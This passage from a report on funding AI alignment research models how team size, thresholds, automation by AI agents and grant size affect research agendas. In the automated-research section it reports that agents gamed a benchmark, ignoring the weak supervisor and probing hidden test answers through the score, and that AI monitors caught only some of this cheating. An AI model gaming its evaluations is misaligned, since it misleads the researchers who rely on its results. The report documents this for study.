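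Hubs such as the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) and Constellation in Berkeley house several organisations. Small teams there share rent and have more colleagues to talk to, which is the main advantage of a large group in Kenna and Berche's model. Kidd says grantmakers also spend time at these hubs. He thinks he would have struggled to expand MATS without the contacts he made at a workshop in the winter of 2021–22. Teams far from London or Berkeley may therefore have a higher minimum scale, even if their offices are cheaper.

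Fellowships spread the cost of recruiting and training. A research leader who mentors fellows can work with several newcomers for a few months without employing them, and the fellows can find out whether they work well together. Cadenza Labs started during an early round of MATS. It grew out of the other junior researcher's work that Hobbhahn had praised.

Fellowships select agendas as well as people. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Its acceptance rate for fellows fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. Kidd says the mentors and their agendas have moved from theory towards experiments, and one critic complained that nearly all the mentors working on the real problems of alignment had gone. A fellowship lowers the minimum size only for agendas whose leaders it accepts. A theory that takes a year to learn is also hard to fit into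 a short programme.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

A large host can provide all the support described in this section at once, and can withdraw it just as quickly. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over those four years.

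OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after about ten months. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to the promised share. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it had to rely on the company's ordinary quarterly budget and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for more. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

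The promise was vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or perhaps 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last plan, OpenAI could have supplied almost nothing in the first year and still claimed to be on schedule. The announcement also said that many teams would contribute to the work, so it didn't clearly reserve the 20% for this team.

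Most of Kahn's sources said chips became harder to get after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its computing budget. One source said the shortage had existed from the start. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach to safety that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

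The team had about 25 people when it closed. If it was that size throughout, it used about 22 researcher-years, more than ARC's estimated sixteen over four years, so it probably did not close for lack of staff. Its weakness was that the company could refuse its requests for chips, and no outside contract guaranteed it a minimum number.

Researchers considering such a host could ask for a stated amount of computing time each quarter, a named person who can approve more, and a notice period before any cut. Even good terms might not survive a fight over who runs the company. Publication gives an agenda some protection, because others can continue the work. In December 2023 the team released its experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, which uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. By August 2024, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu were among the safety researchers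 who had left OpenAI (Fortune, 2024). Leike had moved to Anthropic to continue his work, and Arb Research's 2025 review still listed weak-to-strong generalisation as an active agenda.

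## How automated research changes the minimum

People did nearly all the work in the agendas described so far. By 2026, AI agents could do some of it. An agent is a language model that can run programs, read files, search the web and work through many steps without a person approving each one. If agents write the code, run the experiments and propose methods, a team can replace some of its researchers with computing time. The agenda then needs fewer people at minimum, but more money for compute.

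### A two-input example

Suppose a research project needs two inputs. Execution means coding, training runs and data analysis, which agents can do. Judgement means choosing the question and deciding what the results mean, which only people can do. Each project takes 3.2 researcher-years of execution and 0.8 of judgement, so four people finish one project a year. With E researcher-years of execution and J of judgement, the number of finished projects is

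R = min(E/3.2, J/0.8).

If agents supply all the execution, the four people can spend all their time on judgement and finish five projects a year. Adding more agents would not increase that number. In general, if people must still do a share *h* of the original work, automating the rest multiplies output per person by at most 1/*h*. If judgement makes up half the work, output per person can at most double.

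Automation also changes the budget. Suppose an hour of an agent's time costs $22, a figure from one of the experiments below, and replaces one hour of a researcher's 2,000-hour working year. One project then needs $160,000 for people and about $141,000 for agents, instead of $800,000 for people alone. If judgement were half the work, the total would be $488,000. Checking the agents' work also takes judgement. If it adds 0.4 researcher-years to each project, the greatest possible gain falls from 5 to 3.3.

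The example assumes the strictest case, in which neither input can replace the other at all. Economists measure how easily inputs replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero here. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks with an elasticity between zero and one. Output still has a ceiling in that range if human work is fixed, but in this model the human-only share can shrink as AI improves, which raises the ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that extra compute is worth less if agents can help with only some parts of research.

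Cheaper research labour doesn't reduce the cost of running experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how well research labour can replace computing power in AI development. In one of its models, the two were strong substitutes. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity of substitution was near zero, meaning that labour could hardly replace computing power at all. Researchers whose alignment agenda involves pretraining their own models would still have to pay for every training run, even if AI agents did all the coding.

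### Experiments with a score to improve

Anthropic's first costed experiment, published in April 2026, used the weak-to-strong problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked on. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to find better ways of training a strong model with only a weak model's supervision. The score was the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (s − w)/(c − w),

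where *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *s* is the strong model's accuracy after training under its supervision, and *c* is the strong model's accuracy after training on the correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each given a different and deliberately vague starting direction, reached 0.97 in five days. Their 800 total hours of work cost about $18,000 in computing and model queries, or $22 an hour. That would pay one researcher for about a month at the illustrative salary of $200,000.

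The winning method did less well in other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but produced no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. Anthropic also says that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

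The agents also found ways to cheat. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak model. Others worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks and had to find and disqualify the results. The $18,000 doesn't include the researchers' salaries or the work of building a test that was hard to cheat on.

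A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each team had up to 48 hours to propose training methods, and could read a shared survey of the literature and its members' earlier results. Each method got about 30 minutes on one GPU. Another program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined.

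The teams reduced all ten faults. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison was uneven because each researcher had up to eight hours to write down a method and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' entry was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a direct comparison. The check on general abilities was also loose. On five of the ten faults, the chosen method lowered the instruction-following score by 9.5 to 12 points, and the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

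Still, model queries cost only about $4 an hour per agent, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960 in queries. Five GPUs at $4.50 an hour each would add about $1,080, or somewhat more for the newer chips in the experiment, bringing the total to roughly $2,000 per fault. The 30 human ideas would have cost up to $36,000 if everyone had used the full eight hours.

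### A research question without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that had no benchmark. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training examples. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model queries and a separate GPU budget to write a paper on each question. A member of each human team then reviewed the agent's paper.

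The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the eleven collaborators who made a forecast had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But both reviewers clearly rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original authors, but dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Other AI systems reviewed the work and never recommended acceptance on the agents' strictest internal test. They also raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both agents left more than half of their query budget unspent, so more money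 would probably not have helped.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A repeat of the tabular-data project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, which makes it less likely that a fault in one model or its software caused the original failure.

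The experiments' results are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Agents could make many attempts and keep the best when a program could score each one, but they did badly when the work required deciding whether a question was worth pursuing or an experiment was fair. In terms of the two-input example, agents could supply most of the execution by mid-2026, but not much of the judgement.

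### Which agendas gain most

Automated research immediately helps agendas with a measurable target. Much of iterative alignment has one, as does the search for better variants of a sparse autoencoder. The target still has to be a good one. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), its best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. Someone therefore has to assemble several different tests of each fault and check by hand that they measure it.

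Agents can also take over part of that job. In *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an agent starts from a single example of bad behaviour and writes its own training and test questions. It reduced sycophancy in a small open model from 68% to 42% on an outside benchmark. But people had already decided what counted as sycophancy and what a good answer would look like.

Much of alignment lacks such a target. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree about success, from fuzzy ones, on which they may not. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it proves. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that agents could make these judgements harder to check. Training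 rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss.

This could shift funding towards measurable work. If people must do 20% of the work in one agenda and 80% in another, fully automating the rest multiplies output per person by five in the first and by 1.25 in the second. A funder who compares results per dollar would move money to the first, even if the second were just as important. Wen and colleagues hope for the opposite. They argue that handing well-specified problems to agents would free researchers to work on vaguer ones, but this would happen only if employers and funders let them switch.

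Theory may gain more from automation than the word "fuzzy" suggests. Bowkis and colleagues class proving a mathematical result as a crisp task. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language, can reject the plausible but false proofs that language models sometimes produce. An agent could try thousands of proofs without taking up a mathematician's time. Agents could help the Alignment Research Center by trying to prove its conjecture and to match the accuracy of sampling.

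Agent foundations would gain less from formal checking, because a proof assistant can't check whether a definition of an agent describes the systems researchers are worried about. A correct proof about the wrong definition could even waste their time. Formal checking would help them discard definitions with unwanted consequences, but no experiment yet shows how large that gain is.

### Can a funder now afford more agendas?

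A budget of $2.4 million pays for three four-person teams at $800,000 each, or almost eight automated projects at the example's $301,000 each. But eight projects need 6.4 researcher-years of judgement. If the funder knows only three people who can supply it, those three can cover fewer than four projects, however many agents they have. The field was already short of research leaders, and automation makes that shortage matter more.

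Reading the output also takes people's time. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study proposed 1,601 methods. One person spending half an hour on each would need about five months, so the researchers used AI monitors to look for cheating. The monitors found it in 2.4% of cases, but the agents they caught were not trying hard to hide it. A group that wants stronger assurance needs people to read at least a sample of the logs and a scoring system that the agents can't access.

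The cost of queries varies enormously, as the table shows for agents running day and night.

| Experiment | Cost per hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: one agent, queries only | $4 | $35,000 |
| Wen and colleagues: one agent, including training runs | $22 | $193,000 |
| Kirgis and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol and its subagents, queries only | about $60 | about $500,000 |

The last estimate comes from the repeat run, which spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had almost nothing left for writing the paper. A small grant could easily pay for the cheapest arrangement, but the most expensive would cost as much as two and a half researchers, so a funder can't assume that agents are nearly free.

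Failed automated attempts are also weaker evidence against an agenda than their number implies. The earlier formula for losing confidence after repeated failures assumes that the attempts are independent, but attempts by agents that share a model and a reading list are not. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed used the same basic approach. In a test on disguised harmful requests, giving five agents five different human ideas widened the search only for about the first 20 methods. A hundred such failures may provide little more evidence than a few. An agent could also reject an idea that deserved a proper test, as the premature rejections in Kirgis and colleagues' study show.

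Developers also control access to the best agents and to unreleased models. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. In the part of Chen and colleagues' study closest to a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours retraining an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. An outside group could have paid to use Sonnet 5 but couldn't have obtained the early version of Opus 4.8.

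## How to divide a fixed budget when agendas have thresholds

A funder with a fixed budget has to choose between a few large agendas and many small ones, whether people or AI agents do most of the work. The best choice depends on the response curve, which shows how an agenda's expected results change with the resources it receives.

If each researcher added to an agenda contributes less than the one before, a funder should spread researchers across equally good agendas. With three researchers and three such agendas, each agenda should get one. If an agenda has a threshold, its output follows an S-shaped curve as researchers join. The first few add little, the next few add a lot, and later ones add little because others are already doing most of the useful work.

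Spreading a budget across agendas with thresholds can waste all of it. Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints*, give an extreme example in which a project is worth nothing until it has all the resources it needs. Suppose ten agendas of this kind need four people each and the budget pays for 39. An equal split gives each agenda 3.9 people, so none succeeds. Fully staffing nine agendas produces nine successes and leaves three people over.

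### The response curve and the efficient scale

One formula covers both shapes. Let f(n) be the chance that an agenda with n researchers produces the kind of result the funder wants:

f(n) = p·n^h/(n^h + m^h).

Here p is the chance that the agenda's framing is sound, which limits what the agenda can achieve however many people work on it. The agenda has half its full effect at size m, and h sets how sharp the threshold is. When h is 1 or less, returns diminish from the start. When h is above 1, the curve is S-shaped, and when h is very large, it is close to a step at m. No one seems to have fitted this formula to alignment agendas, so the numbers below are all illustrative.

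The table gives points on two curves with p = 0.2 and m = 6.

| Researchers | Chance of success, no threshold (h = 1) | Chance of success, threshold (h = 3) | Percentage points per researcher (h = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.74 |
| 6 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.67 |
| 8 | 11.4% | 14.1% | 1.76 |
| 10 | 12.5% | 16.4% | 1.64 |
| 15 | 14.3% | 18.8% | 1.25 |
| 30 | 16.7% | 19.8% | 0.66 |

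The efficient scale is the size at which the last column peaks. To find it, divide f(n) by n:

f(n)/n = p·n^(h−1)/(n^h + m^h).

At the peak the derivative is zero, which requires

(h − 1)(n^h + m^h) = h·n^h, so n* = m(h − 1)^(1/h) for h above 1.

With m = 6 and h = 3, the efficient scale n* is 7.6 researchers. It doesn't depend on the chance p, so a more promising agenda deserves priority but doesn't need a bigger team. For any sharpness h of 2 or more, n* lies between m and about 1.32m, so a funder could estimate it fairly well from m alone. For h of 1 or less, the smallest possible team gives the best return per researcher.

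### Thirty researchers

Suppose a funder can pay for thirty researchers and knows of plenty of agendas with p = 0.2, m = 6 and h = 3. The value of m lies between the one to five people who seem enough for a first experimental finding and the ten or more behind lines of work that others have built on. Suppose also that the agendas are independent, meaning that the success or failure of one doesn't change the chances of another. If N researchers split equally among A agendas, the chance of at least one success is

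1 − [1 − f(N/A)]^A.

| Agendas | Researchers on each | With a threshold (h = 3) | Without one (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20% | 17% |
| 3 | 10 | 42% | 33% |
| 4 | 7.5 | 43% | 38% |
| 5 | 6 | 41% | 41% |
| 10 | 3 | 20% | 50% |
| 30 | 1 | 3% | 58% |

With a threshold, it is best to divide the thirty people among four agendas. An equal split would put 7.5 people on each team, but two teams of eight and two of seven do almost exactly as well. The chance of success is nearly the same with three, four or five agendas, but it halves when the number goes from five to ten. Ten agendas do about as well as one. A single team of thirty will almost certainly succeed if its framing is sound, but there is only a one in five chance that it is. Ten framings probably include one or two sound ones, but a team of three is too small to make much progress on them.

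A smaller budget favors fewer agendas. With twelve researchers, two agendas narrowly beat one (19.0% against 17.8%), but with nine, one agenda beats two (15.4% against 11.5%). Two agendas become the better choice between eleven and twelve researchers, or at about $2.3 million a year if each researcher costs an illustrative $200,000. A funder with less than that should back a single agenda, if the assumptions hold and nobody else is funding any of the agendas.

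### If m or h is wrong

The assumptions may well not hold, so the next table gives the best number of agendas for thirty researchers at other values of m and h, with the chance of at least one success in brackets.

| | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 3 | 30 (79%) | 9 or 10 (65%) | 8 (68%) | 7 or 8 (75%) |
| m = 6 | 30 (58%) | 5 (41%) | 4 (43%) | 4 (50%) |
| m = 12 | 30 (37%) | 2 (23%) | 2 (25%) | 2 (29%) |

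If there is a clear threshold, its sharpness hardly affects how many agendas are worth funding, but doubling m roughly halves that number. The more important uncertainty is whether there is a threshold at all. Evidence from other sciences suggests that any threshold is gentler than h = 3. In Kenna and Berche's model, a small group's total strength grows no faster than the square of its size, which corresponds to an h of at most 2. The biology laboratories studied by Cook and colleagues had diminishing returns from the start. At h = 1.5 and m = 6, the best number of agendas would be seven or eight.

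Neither study measured the chance that a new line of research succeeds, so a funder can't take h from either, but it can compare how much each possible mistake would lower the chance of success. Backing four agendas when there is no threshold lowers it from 58% to 38%, while backing thirty when h is 3 lowers it from 43% to 3%.

Overestimating m and underestimating it also have unequal consequences. Here h stays at 3, and the funder must choose how many agendas to fund before learning m.

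| Agendas funded | If m = 3 | If m = 6 | If m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 34% | 25% |
| 4 | 57% | 43% | 15% |
| 8 | 68% | 27% | 5% |

Splitting the budget among eight agendas is the best choice if teams of three or four are big enough, but a very bad one if they aren't. Funding two is never a very bad choice, but it gives up much of the achievable chance when m is small. If the three values of m are equally likely, the average chance is 38% for four agendas, 33% for eight and 32% for two. These figures assume that the funder can't move people after early results show which teams are too small.

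### Agendas that differ

Real agendas also differ from each other in p, in m and in how much a success would be worth. If v is that worth, the funder wants the staff numbers n₁, n₂ and so on that maximise

v₁f₁(n₁) + v₂f₂(n₂) + …

without exceeding the budget. Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, study this problem for S-shaped curves in general. Their applications include auction bids, network traffic and a politician's choice of positions. A funder who cares only about getting at least one success can use the same method, because taking logarithms turns the chance that every agenda fails into a sum of S-shaped terms.

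Udell and Boyd prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. With diminishing returns, a funder could move one researcher at a time to wherever they would add most, and stop when no move helped. With thresholds, this procedure can stop at a bad split. For example, moving one person from the worked example's agenda, staffed with fifteen people, to an otherwise identical empty one lowers the expected number of successes from 0.188 to 0.186, but moving seven raises it to 0.263. The funder therefore has to compare whole combinations of agendas, and with 70 agendas there are about 10²¹ ways to choose which ones to staff.

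However, no good split leaves two agendas on the steep lower part of the curve, where each recruit adds more than the one before. If two agendas were both there, the funder could gain, or at worst break even, by moving a researcher from one to the other. The next move in the same direction would then gain more than the last. It would pay to continue until one agenda was empty or the other had left the steep part. In the worked example, that part ends at

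m[(h − 1)/(h + 1)]^(1/h) ≈ 4.8 researchers,

so at most one agenda should have fewer than five people. Udell and Boyd's auction example shows the same pattern. In their solution for 36 items, nearly every bid is either zero or large enough to have passed the steep part.

Udell and Boyd find a good split by replacing the lower part of each curve with a straight line from zero that just touches the curve. For the curve used here, the line touches at n*, because f(n)/n is highest there. This simplified problem is easy to solve. Their companion paper proves that, with one shared resource, some solution to it falls short of the true best by no more than the largest gap between a line and its curve, however many projects there are. In the worked example, that gap is about 0.03 of a success. If the funder had to ration researchers, computing and managers separately, the limit on the shortfall would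 be the sum of the three largest gaps. For a funder with one main budget, the mathematics is therefore a much smaller obstacle than not knowing the curves.

When agendas share the same h, the expected value per researcher at the efficient scale is proportional to vp/m, so a less promising agenda can rank ahead of a more promising one. For example, three equally valuable agendas might all have h = 3, with p = 0.3 and m = 10 for a large experimental programme, p = 0.2 and m = 6 for a smaller one, and p = 0.1 and m = 2 for a theory agenda. With twelve researchers, putting everyone on the large programme gives a 19% chance of at least one success, while putting four on each agenda gives 15%. The best split is nine on the smaller experimental programme and three on theory, which gives 22%. With thirty researchers, all three agendas are worth funding, with about 16 people on the large programme,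 10 on the smaller one and 4 on theory.

### How researchers would divide themselves

So far the funder has decided which agenda each researcher works on. Philosophers of science have asked how researchers would divide among rival approaches if they chose for themselves, and whether that division would be a good one. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule and have two methods to choose from. Each chemist may sensibly pick the more promising method, but then nobody tries the other one, and the community fails if the chosen method can't work.

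Kitcher works out the best division for two response curves. With diminishing returns, n people succeed with a method with probability p(1 − e^(−cn)), where c measures how quickly the method responds to effort. If N people are available, the better method should get

n = [cN + ln(p₁/p₂)]/2c.

With twenty chemists, c = 0.1 and prospects of 50% and 25%, about thirteen should use the better method and seven the other.

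Kitcher's other curve has what he calls a "critical mass" of workers. Let s be the number of people a method can usefully absorb, and p its chance of success with a full team. With n people, the chance is p(3n²/s² − 2n³/s³) up to s and p beyond it. Suppose two methods each have an s of eight, and p is 50% for one and 40% for the other. With sixteen people or more, both can have a full team. With eight or fewer, everyone should use the better method. With twelve, putting six on each gives a 76% chance of success, although neither team is full. Putting eight on the better method and four on the other gives only 70%. Kitcher adds the two methods' chances because he assumes that at most one can succeed. He made this assumption to simplify the algebra, but it makes variety more valuable than it would be if the methods were independent.

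Selfish chemists may divide themselves between methods better than high-minded ones. If a prize goes to someone who used the successful method, each person using a crowded method has a small chance of winning, so some will leave it. With a threshold, though, they can get stuck on one method. When all twenty chemists use the better method, each has a 2.5% chance of the prize. One who left alone would have a 1.7% chance, so nobody leaves, but two who left together would have 3.1% each. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can move a group at once. A funder can do the same by offering to pay for a complete team.

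In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens explains the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first as a way to allocate resources among research programmes to society's benefit. He compares it with a scheme that rewards people according to how much they add to their project's chance of success. Muldoon and Weisberg point out in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011) that Strevens's account requires diminishing marginal returns.

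That requirement matters a lot for new agendas. In the thirty-researcher example, an eleventh person joining a team of ten adds 0.76 percentage points to the chance of success, while the founder of a new agenda adds 0.09. Someone rewarded for their own contribution would join an existing team rather than found a new agenda until the team had nineteen people, two and a half times the efficient scale. Under diminishing returns, people rewarded this way would found new agendas much earlier.

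Kitcher's and Strevens's models assume that scientists know where everyone else is working and agree on each project's chances. Muldoon and Weisberg also question these assumptions. In a simulation of 500 scientists and two projects, they let each scientist see only colleagues within a certain distance. As that distance shrank, more scientists chose the easier project than was best, and eventually nobody worked on the harder one. When scientists had different opinions about how hard the projects were, between 1% and 12% of them ended up on the wrong project in the main tests. These simulations don't test thresholds, however, because the success formula as printed, K/(1 + e^(−rN)), gives a project half its maximum chance of success when nobody works on it, and each added scientist raises that chance by less than the one before.

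All these models start with a fixed list of approaches. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) objects that someone has to invent new theories, and that this takes the same labour as developing old ones. If a funder assigned two of the thirty researchers to look for new agendas, the chance of a success on the existing four would fall from 43% to 41%. That small loss would be worth accepting if the search often found agendas worth funding.

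### Framings that fail together

The result of the worked example depends heavily on the assumption that each agenda's framing is sound or unsound independently of the others. The table changes only how the framings are related, keeping the four teams of 7.5 people and the 20% chance that each framing is sound.

| Relation between the four agendas | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Four framings, of which at most one can be sound | 53% |
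| Four independent framings | 43% |
| Two independent framings, with two agendas each | 32% |
| One framing shared by all four | 20% |

If all four agendas share a framing, they do no better than a single team of thirty. In the two-framing case, merging each pair into a team of fifteen would raise the chance slightly, to 34%. Several agendas within a framing are useful only if they cover different ways its methods could fail. Under the formula, covering these adds little, because a big enough team is almost certain to succeed when its framing is sound.

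*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* makes a similar point about research in general. Society usually gains from running several projects on the same problem, unless increasing returns to scale outweigh the benefit of variety. But scientists who pursue similar projects face highly correlated risks, so they tend to duplicate one another's successes.

Many alignment agendas share assumptions, so they can fail together. Sparse coding, reverse engineering and pragmatic interpretability all depend on researchers being able to learn something useful about safety from a model's internals. If that is impossible for the most capable models, a funder's ten interpretability grants will all fail. A more varied portfolio might fund one team working on interpretability, another on the control of untrusted models and a third on mathematical theory. Even these could fail together, for example if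 nobody can get access to the systems that matter.

### Findings that help rival agendas

Results from one agenda can also make another more productive, which favours spreading. Suppose each researcher elsewhere in the portfolio helps an agenda as much as a small fraction *t* of a researcher working on it. An agenda with n people then has an effective size of

n + t(N − n).

With thirty researchers and t = 5%, the best number of agendas rises only from four to five, and the chance of a success rises from 43% to 49%. With t = 10%, the best plan is thirty agendas with one person each, which gives a 73% chance. Each researcher then has the equivalent of 2.9 colleagues, enough to reach the steep part of the curve. A modest change in t, which has not been measured, can therefore greatly change the best split.

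A general value of 10% is probably too high, since it means a mathematician studying definitions of agency gains as much from each experimenter in the portfolio as the experimenters gain from each other. Agendas that help each other a lot usually use similar methods, so they are also the most likely to fail together. Shared tools are a partial exception, because an open model with published training data, for example, helps people who disagree about almost everything else.

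Some theoretical work supports funding unusual research for its effect on other researchers. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated communities of "followers", who build on approaches others have tried, and "mavericks", who avoid them. Adding mavericks made the followers more productive. If alignment works like this, a small agenda that never reaches its own goal may still justify its cost, and judging agendas only by their own successes will undervalue it.

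### Other funders' money

A funder who ignores other funders' grants can misjudge where an agenda is on its curve. Suppose a small funder can pay for four researchers, and all agendas have the p, m and h of the worked example. Starting a new agenda with them gives it a 4.6% chance of success. Adding them to an agenda where someone else already pays for five people raises its chance by 8.1 points, because the team goes from below the efficient scale to just above it. Adding them to a team of fifteen raises its chance by only 0.6 points. A small funder therefore often does best by funding a promising team that is a few people short of the efficient scale.

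This works only if the other funder stays. If it responds to the new grant by spending its money elsewhere, the agenda shrinks from five people to four, and the small funder has made things worse. Two funders may also each add four people to the same team, or each wait for the other. Like Muldoon and Weisberg's scientists, they can see only part of what others are doing. Sharing lists of planned grants would help them coordinate, but it wouldn't resolve disagreements about which agendas are promising. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that a project's assumptions are either right or wrong, so a probability such as p = 0.2 can only express how someone would bet. Two careful funders can reasonably bet differently.

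At the level of the whole field, N counts all researchers. If m is 6, the average of about nine people per agenda is above the efficient scale, so the problem is that some agendas have over a hundred people while others have two or three. If m is 12, the efficient scale is about 15, and the 620 people in the September 2025 headcount are enough for only 41 agendas.

### Researchers who will not move

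All the calculations assume that researchers are interchangeable, but a specialist in neural-network training can't replace a mathematician, and few people will drop an idea they believe in because a funder's calculations favor another. Kitcher mentions that the difficulty of retraining is an obstacle to dividing researchers well across fields. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues more generally that individual self-interest alone can't explain how researchers divide their work, because institutions inside and outside science also affect it.

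Suppose thirty researchers already work in ten teams of three, which gives a 20% chance of at least one success. Concentrating them in four larger teams would more than double that chance, but only if all eighteen people from the six closed teams agreed to move. If half of them moved and the others left the field, the chance would be 28%, and if only five moved, it would be 19%, slightly lower than with the ten small teams. Merging improves the chance only if at least six of the eighteen would move, assuming they are immediately as useful in their new agenda as the people already there.

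A funder can find this out simply by asking the researchers before it closes anything. It has more freedom with people who haven't yet chosen an agenda, such as new graduates and fellows, so steering them can often produce a better split than moving established teams. The only realistic options for an established team may be to add people or leave it as it is.

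## Few large grants or many small ones: the evidence and the funders' choices

Several alignment funders made much larger grants in 2026 than a year earlier. Most studies of other sciences support smaller grants, because researchers with a lot of grant money usually produce less per dollar than researchers with a little. But nearly everyone in those studies already had a salary and a place to work, which a new alignment organisation has to pay for.

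### Returns to larger grants in other sciences

The government of Québec keeps a database of research funding at the province's universities. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, used it to match 12,720 researchers' grants from 1998 to 2012 with their papers from 2000 to 2013. In health and in the social sciences, about 20% of the researchers shared 80% of the money. For each field, Mongeon and colleagues fitted the curve

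Q = αK^β,

where Q is a researcher's yearly output, K is the researcher's yearly funding, and α and β are constants. If β is below 1, doubling someone's money less than doubles their output. The table gives β for all papers and for papers among the most-cited 10% in their speciality.

| Field | Papers, everyone | Top-cited papers, everyone | Papers, without outliers | Top-cited papers, without outliers |
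|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 1.22 |
| Social sciences | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

When all researchers are included, every value is far below 1. In natural sciences and engineering, researchers with twice the funding publish only 25% more papers. If the money caused the difference, splitting one large grant between two similar researchers would produce about 60% more papers than giving it all to one.

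These estimates depend heavily on a few unusual people. The 20 best-funded researchers in natural sciences and engineering received 40 times as much as the others on average, but published only five times as many papers, with slightly fewer citations per paper. Mongeon and colleagues found that many of them were deans or department heads, who may lend their names to applications while other people do the research.

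Leaving out the outliers, about 2% of the field, raises β to 0.92 for papers and 1.22 for top-cited papers. A value above 1 means larger grants bring more than proportional returns. This reversal is uncertain too, because the outliers also included people who did excellent work with little money, and removing them makes funding look more useful than it is. A smoothed curve through the remaining researchers' data still turned downwards above about C$300,000 a year.

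Other studies have mostly found falling returns too. Mongeon and colleagues cite Fortin and Currie (2013), who found this among Canadian biologists and chemists and also favoured many small grants. They also cite a study of 720 American bioscientists, in which a 10% larger laboratory budget was associated with 7.5% more articles. *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects* (Parhizkari and Ghiasi, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Wahls in which less prestigious American institutions produced 65% more publications per dollar than prestigious ones.

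Research councils have not always followed this evidence. Parhizkari and Ghiasi examined 24 years of grants from NSERC, Canada's research council for natural sciences and engineering. They found that total funding rose while the number of funded projects fell, especially after 2017.

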